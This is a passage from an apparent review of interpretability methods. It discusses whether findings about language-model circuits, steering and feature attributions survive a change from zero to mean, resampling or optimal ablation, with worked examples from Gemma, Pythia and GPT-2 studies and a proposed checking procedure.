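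The loss also has a more basic limitation, because it reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's results support this caution, since their misleading successes were often the ones closest to natural activations.

Liu and Chen therefore applied the penalty further downstream. During DAS training on GPT-2, they penalised edits that moved later MLP activations away from those of natural prompts with the intended answer. On the gender task, the share of successful edits that worked mainly through silent, hijack or distributed pathways fell from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could still change the answer through the normal mechanism.

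For restricted DAS, the penalty lowered the success rate, but planted pathways still dominated 92–100% of the remaining successes. The penalty also remains largely untested on in-range pathways, the hardest case, because ordinary DAS didn't rely on them in these runs even without it. Liu and Chen tried the penalty only on GPT-2.

### Learning what natural activations look like

If researchers had a good model of natural activations, they could keep any edit close to those activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for a few concepts with a simple structure in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven days of the week form a loop. A straight line between two days passes through the inside of the loop, where natural activations are rare, so the researchers fitted a smooth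 curve through the seven averages and moved activations along it.

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Straight-line steering made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs deviated from the model's natural ones along the whole path. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curve did 2.8 times better on average.

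They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths resembled the curve more than the straight line did. This might suggest that natural outputs require natural activations, but they searched only 32 of the directions along which natural activations vary most. That could exclude the dormant directions behind the subspace illusion, along which natural activations hardly vary.

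Fitting such a curve requires labelled examples and a concept with a known shape. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need for labels by training an autoencoder to learn the surface from the data.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) make no assumption about the shape. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, on one billion activations from a language model. To correct an edited activation, they rescale it, mix it with an equal share of random noise, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Because the diffusion model was trained on natural activations, its output tends to resemble them. More noise allows a stronger correction but destroys more of the original information.

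Fréchet distance measures how much two sets of activations differ, and is zero if they have the same mean and the same spread in every direction. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for generated activations and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The distance between two sets of real activations was 0.22. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the generated activations had a much smaller advantage over the reconstructions, at 5.93 against 6.91.

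The correction made steered text more fluent at the same steering strength. One uncorrected completion repeated "I was a very good student" three times, while the corrected version was an ordinary sentence. But applying the correction to unedited activations raised the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder.

Luo and colleagues' diffusion model handles one token at a time and receives no information about the prompt, so it can produce an activation that is natural for some text but not for that prompt. It could also undo an ablation by restoring an erased concept that it can infer from the rest of the activation. Luo and colleagues measured fluency and the strength of the steered concept, so their results don't show whether a corrected activation produces its answer through the language model's normal mechanism.

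## Which findings survive a change of perturbation?

No detector or penalty can yet certify an intervention on an ordinary model. A simpler check is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement value and see whether the conclusion holds. Several studies have done this. Some conclusions barely changed, one effect reversed, and another seemed to vanish partly because the second ablation reduced accuracy too much for the effect to be measured.

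### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether the circuit found for one task matters more to that task than the circuits found for other tasks. It covers six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits consist of either components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an attribution method picked the top 10% of the model's components or neurons, and the task's circuit included those picked for at least half of the prompts.

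The test ablates a circuit and measures how much accuracy the model loses:

specificity gap = loss on a task from ablating its own circuit − average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

The table gives the average gap in percentage points. EAP-IG and RelP are attribution methods that use gradients to estimate every part's effect at once, which is much faster than ablating the parts one by one.

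| Circuits | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Neuron circuits are far more specific than component circuits under both zero and mean ablation. Under both, ablating a circuit also reduced accuracy more, on average, than ablating a random set with the same number and mix of parts. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for components and at least 0.80 for neurons.

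The component result survived for a structural reason. The EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, largely because they contained the same MLP blocks. If two circuits consist of nearly the same blocks, ablating one is nearly the same as ablating the other, so the gap between their effects will be small whatever replacement value is used. Neuron circuits barely overlap, so their result has no similar guarantee.

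The exceptions also survived the change from zero to mean ablation. RelP's component gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points under zero ablation and 16.2 and 12.8 under mean ablation. In the other three models it stayed between −1.0 and 3.5 points. Its sign changed in two of them, but that means little when the gap is so close to zero.

In this study, the search method seems to matter more than the ablation. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. Both methods score parts by comparing a prompt with a corrupted version, so the rerun changed the replacement value only when testing circuits, not when searching for them.

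### A small advantage in 75 circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reran a test in which the disputed effect was only two or three percentage points. A model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. The rule is the same for common and rare words. The study drew its words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixture of all four. It ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

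Circuits from different bands looked different. In the largest model, two such circuits overlapped by only 37% on average. To see whether the differences mattered, the study started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found for only one condition, and compared the gains in accuracy:

advantage = gain on the circuit's own condition − average gain on the other conditions

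The table gives the advantage in percentage points, with Cohen's d in brackets. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the results, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Model | Resampling | p-value, resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.3 (0.51) | 0.004 | 1.6 (0.28) | 1.2 (0.18) |
| 160M | 2.2 (0.29) | < 0.001 | 1.5 (0.10) | 0.0 (0.00) |
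| 410M | 1.6 (0.16) | 0.004 | 6.8 (0.39) | −0.1 (−0.16) |
| 1B | 2.8 (0.24) | 0.001 | 6.9 (0.56) | 0.0 (−0.14) |
| 1.4B | 2.3 (0.26) | 0.028 | 4.8 (0.56) | 0.1 (0.15) |

The advantage is statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, where p-values range from 0.094 to 0.211. Under zero ablation it almost disappears, and in two models it reverses slightly. The values of d are only a rough guide, because the paper also reports a second set for resampling, from 0.22 to 0.71, that better fits its published averages and spreads.

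*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that the advantage is probably a product of resampling, but its own figures only weakly support this. In the three larger models, the advantage was more than twice as large under mean ablation as under resampling, so it lacked significance under mean ablation because the results were noisier, not because the effect was smaller. When the study added a band of very rare words, the average advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three runs for every model. Two of the five p-values then fell below 0.05, although the paper treats them as exploratory.

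Zero ablation can't settle the question either. It left the three larger models with almost no correct answers, so their accuracy could not differ much between kinds of words.

A result that is significant under one ablation and not under another doesn't show that the effect differs between them. The paper makes this point when it repeats the study on subject–verb agreement. One model had a significant advantage of 1.9 points under resampling, but only 0.2 under zero ablation and about zero under mean ablation. Yet direct comparisons between the ablations found no reliable difference. The p-value was 0.22 for resampling against zero ablation. For resampling against mean ablation it was 0.037, which rose to 0.093 after correction for testing five models. The same caution applies to the copying task.

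The paper's main finding, that the circuits are largely interchangeable, survives the change of perturbation better. Under resampling, edges found for one condition helped the others 81–97% as much as they helped their own. Under mean ablation the figure was 66–96%, though in the three larger models the shared edges alone gave almost no accuracy. The method can also detect circuits that are not interchangeable. The researchers trained small transformers to answer either by copying or from a memorised table, depending on a cue, and edges found for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

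The researchers also tested the main finding without using circuits. They took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 96% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in three of the five models the swap worked best after the last layer. The swapped state alone determines the next word there, so the swap would succeed however the model had worked out the answer. In the other two models, only two layers remained after the swap.

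### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. GPT-2 small rarely fails at the IOI task, and in one test it got 225 of 26,000 prompts wrong. The researchers measured how often a circuit chose the model's answer on prompts the model got right and on prompts it got wrong. The table gives the first percentage minus the second, so a large gap means that the circuit fails to reproduce many of the model's errors.

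| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 84.3 | 50.5 | 90.0 |
| IOI, ACDC | 85.5 | 66.8 | 91.6 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 57.4 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 86.9 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Python documentation, found by hand | 41.3 | 8.2 | 39.1 |
| Python documentation, ACDC (129 edges) | 14.4 | 15.4 | 41.9 |
| Python documentation, ACDC (52 edges) | 37.6 | 17.1 | 39.8 |
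| Python documentation, EAP-IG | −3.8 | 0.0 | 29.9 |

On IOI, the gap is at least 46 points for every circuit and ablation. On the documentation task, the gap depends heavily on the ablation. The EAP-IG circuit has no gap under resampling and a 30-point gap under optimal ablation. The confidence intervals on that task extend only about two points either way, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

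A narrower gap isn't necessarily a better result. For the hand-found documentation circuit, resampling cut the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly by lowering agreement on correct answers from 77% to 47%. Agreement on errors rose only from 36% to 39%.

Resampling also made the hand-found IOI circuit reproduce 41% of the model's errors, compared with 15% under mean ablation, but the circuit's agreement on correct answers fell from 99.5% to 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues allowed only two answers on this task, so a circuit that resampling disrupts will match some of the model's mistakes by chance. They also found that just shifting the scores towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors as using replacement values from prompts the model had got wrong.

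Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, and less confident answers are easier to disturb. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers given with equal confidence. The gap remained in every IOI test and in most of the documentation tests. With mean ablation, they also closed much of the IOI gap by restoring omitted attention heads at selected positions. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75%, while lowering agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. The hand-found circuit therefore seems to leave out computations that contribute to the model's mistakes.

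### One head and one feature

In a much smaller experiment, changing the perturbation reversed the sign of the effect. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in which one feature responds when a word appears for the second time. The test sequences had the form A B … A, so the model should continue with B. Zeroing attention head 3 in layer 12 lowered the feature's activation by 57%, which suggests that the head drives the feature. But replacing the head's output with its average over the test sequences raised the activation by 7%.

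No other head took its place under mean ablation. The largest change from any head in the layer was about 14%, also an increase. Ablating head 6, however, lowered a different feature by about 30% with either method.

The experiment covers one layer of one model, uses artificial sequences and includes no resampling test. It shows what can happen but not how often.

### Why patching and ablation can both be right

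Such a conflict doesn't require a broken model or an unnatural state. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which every component simply adds its contribution to a score. Let the weight be how strongly the score responds to a component. Then:

effect of patching = weight × (value on the other input − value on this input)

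effect of ablation = weight × (0 − value on this input)

Patching depends on how much a component's level differs between two inputs (its *contrast*), while ablation depends on its *level* on one of them. A component can have the same high level on both inputs, and so no contrast, or a large contrast even though its level is close to zero on the input used for ablation.

Khemais constructs a case in which every patch changes the answer but no single ablation does. Suppose a model adds the outputs of two components and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Each component outputs 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so A scores 2 and B scores −1. The table shows the effect of replacing one component's output on input B. The last row applies the same arithmetic to mean ablation.

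| Replacement for one component | Score on input B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | No |
| Its value on input A | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Zero | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | No |
| Its mean over A and B | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | No |

A researcher who only patched would correctly call each component sufficient to change the answer, and one who only ablated would correctly call each dispensable. The components don't interact, so this disagreement is separate from the interaction effects that arise in ordinary patching.

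The same arithmetic can produce the reversal in Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the feature's value is 100, head 3 contributes 57 of that on the tested word, and the head's average contribution over the reference data is 64. Zeroing the head lowers the feature to 43. Mean ablation replaces 57 with 64, which raises the feature to 107. These results match the observed changes of −57% and +7%, but the experiment didn't establish that the changes arose this way.

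Real transformers are not purely additive, because ablating a head changes the input to later layers. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and compared the additive model's predictions with the results of 39 ablations. The predictions tended to get worse as this knock-on effect grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones cleanly in the first 14 ablations, but it failed on the other 25. So although the theorem shows that a disagreement *can* be innocent, researchers still have to check each case.

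### When agreement adds little

Agreement between ablations is more informative when the ablations differ more. Peak ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its most common value, illustrates this. Pochinkov and colleagues find that value by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest bin. They propose that a neuron has a default value when nothing it responds to is present, and that inserting any other constant adds noise.

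The choice between the mean and the peak matters for a neuron with two common values. If it outputs −3 on 60% of inputs and 5 on the other 40%, its mean is 0.2, which it never outputs, while its peak, or most common value, is −3. The neuron does normally output −3, but that value may also signal to later layers that the input belongs to the 60% group.

But most of the neurons in that study have values centred on zero, so the peak, the mean and zero are almost the same number. Testing all three is therefore close to repeating one experiment. In the vision transformer, accuracy depended more on which neurons were chosen than on which of the three methods was used.

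Agreement between two ablations is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an ablation always confirms a true claim but also confirms a false one 20% of the time. One confirmation raises the probability of the claim to 83%. A second confirmation, from a different ablation with the same error rate, raises it to 96% if the two ablations' errors are independent, but leaves it at 83% if they err in exactly the same cases.

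Flaws shared by several perturbations can be hard to see. Zero and mean ablation both insert a constant, so both can activate a backup module that makes an important component look useless. Two averages over prompts that all contain a repeated name both preserve the repetition. Insertion-test rankings of saliency maps stayed fairly steady across eleven fill-in methods, probably because every version of the test relied mostly on unnatural images. A search and a test can also share a flaw, as when a researcher uses resampling both to find a circuit and to judge it.

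### A procedure for checking across families

These cases suggest a procedure:

1. **State the question.** Say which information the component is supposed to carry, and to what. Much of the dispute over texture bias came from tests that answered different questions.
2. **Choose families that answer it.** Zeroing tests whether the model needs a component's output at all. Mean, optimal and random resample ablation test whether it needs the part that varies with the input. Paired patching tests what distinguishes two inputs. Use at least two families that are likely to fail in different ways.
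3. **Name the reference data.** List what all the reference inputs have in common, because an average over them will keep it.
4. **Include a random control.** Ablate random parts of the same number and type, and check that the model still has enough accuracy for an effect to show.
5. **Compare signs, then ranks, then sizes.** Test the difference between ablations directly instead of counting which results are significant. Sizes are the least likely to match, since even the score of a fixed circuit can vary widely with the test, as Miller and colleagues found on IOI.
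6. **Check for off-manifold effects.** Move the activation gradually from its original value to the replacement and look for sudden jumps, or clamp later neurons to their natural ranges.

Zeroing head 3 in Gemma-2-2B doesn't show whether the head signals to the feature that a word has appeared before, because zeroing also removes anything the head outputs on every input. Mean ablation would be a better choice, but the average here is taken over test sequences that all contain a repetition, so it may keep that signal. If the feature simply added up its inputs, and the average came from the tested position, mean ablation would leave the feature's average level unchanged whatever the head contributed.

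A better replacement would be the head's average over similar sequences without a repetition. The researcher could add a paired patch from the same sequence with the first A replaced by a different word, which removes the repetition without changing the tested word. The other heads in the layer can serve as a rough control. Under zero ablation, head 3 stands out from them, since the next largest fall among the reported heads was 19%. Under mean ablation, the signs change and head 2 moves the feature most, so neither the direction of the effects nor the ranking of the heads is the same under both ablations.

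To check for off-manifold effects, the researcher could scale head 3's output down to zero in small steps. A steady fall in the feature's activation would fit the additive explanation. A sudden fall would need more investigation, because it could come from an off-manifold effect or from the autoencoder's cutoff. This autoencoder keeps only its 100 strongest features for each word, so a modest decline can push a feature off the list.

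The results so far show that the feature depends on head 3 producing some output, but not whether the head carries the repetition signal, so it is too early to say whether head 3 drives the feature. If the feature's activation dropped with both new replacements, the claim about repetition would have good support. If it dropped with neither, the effect of zeroing would probably come from the head's constant output.
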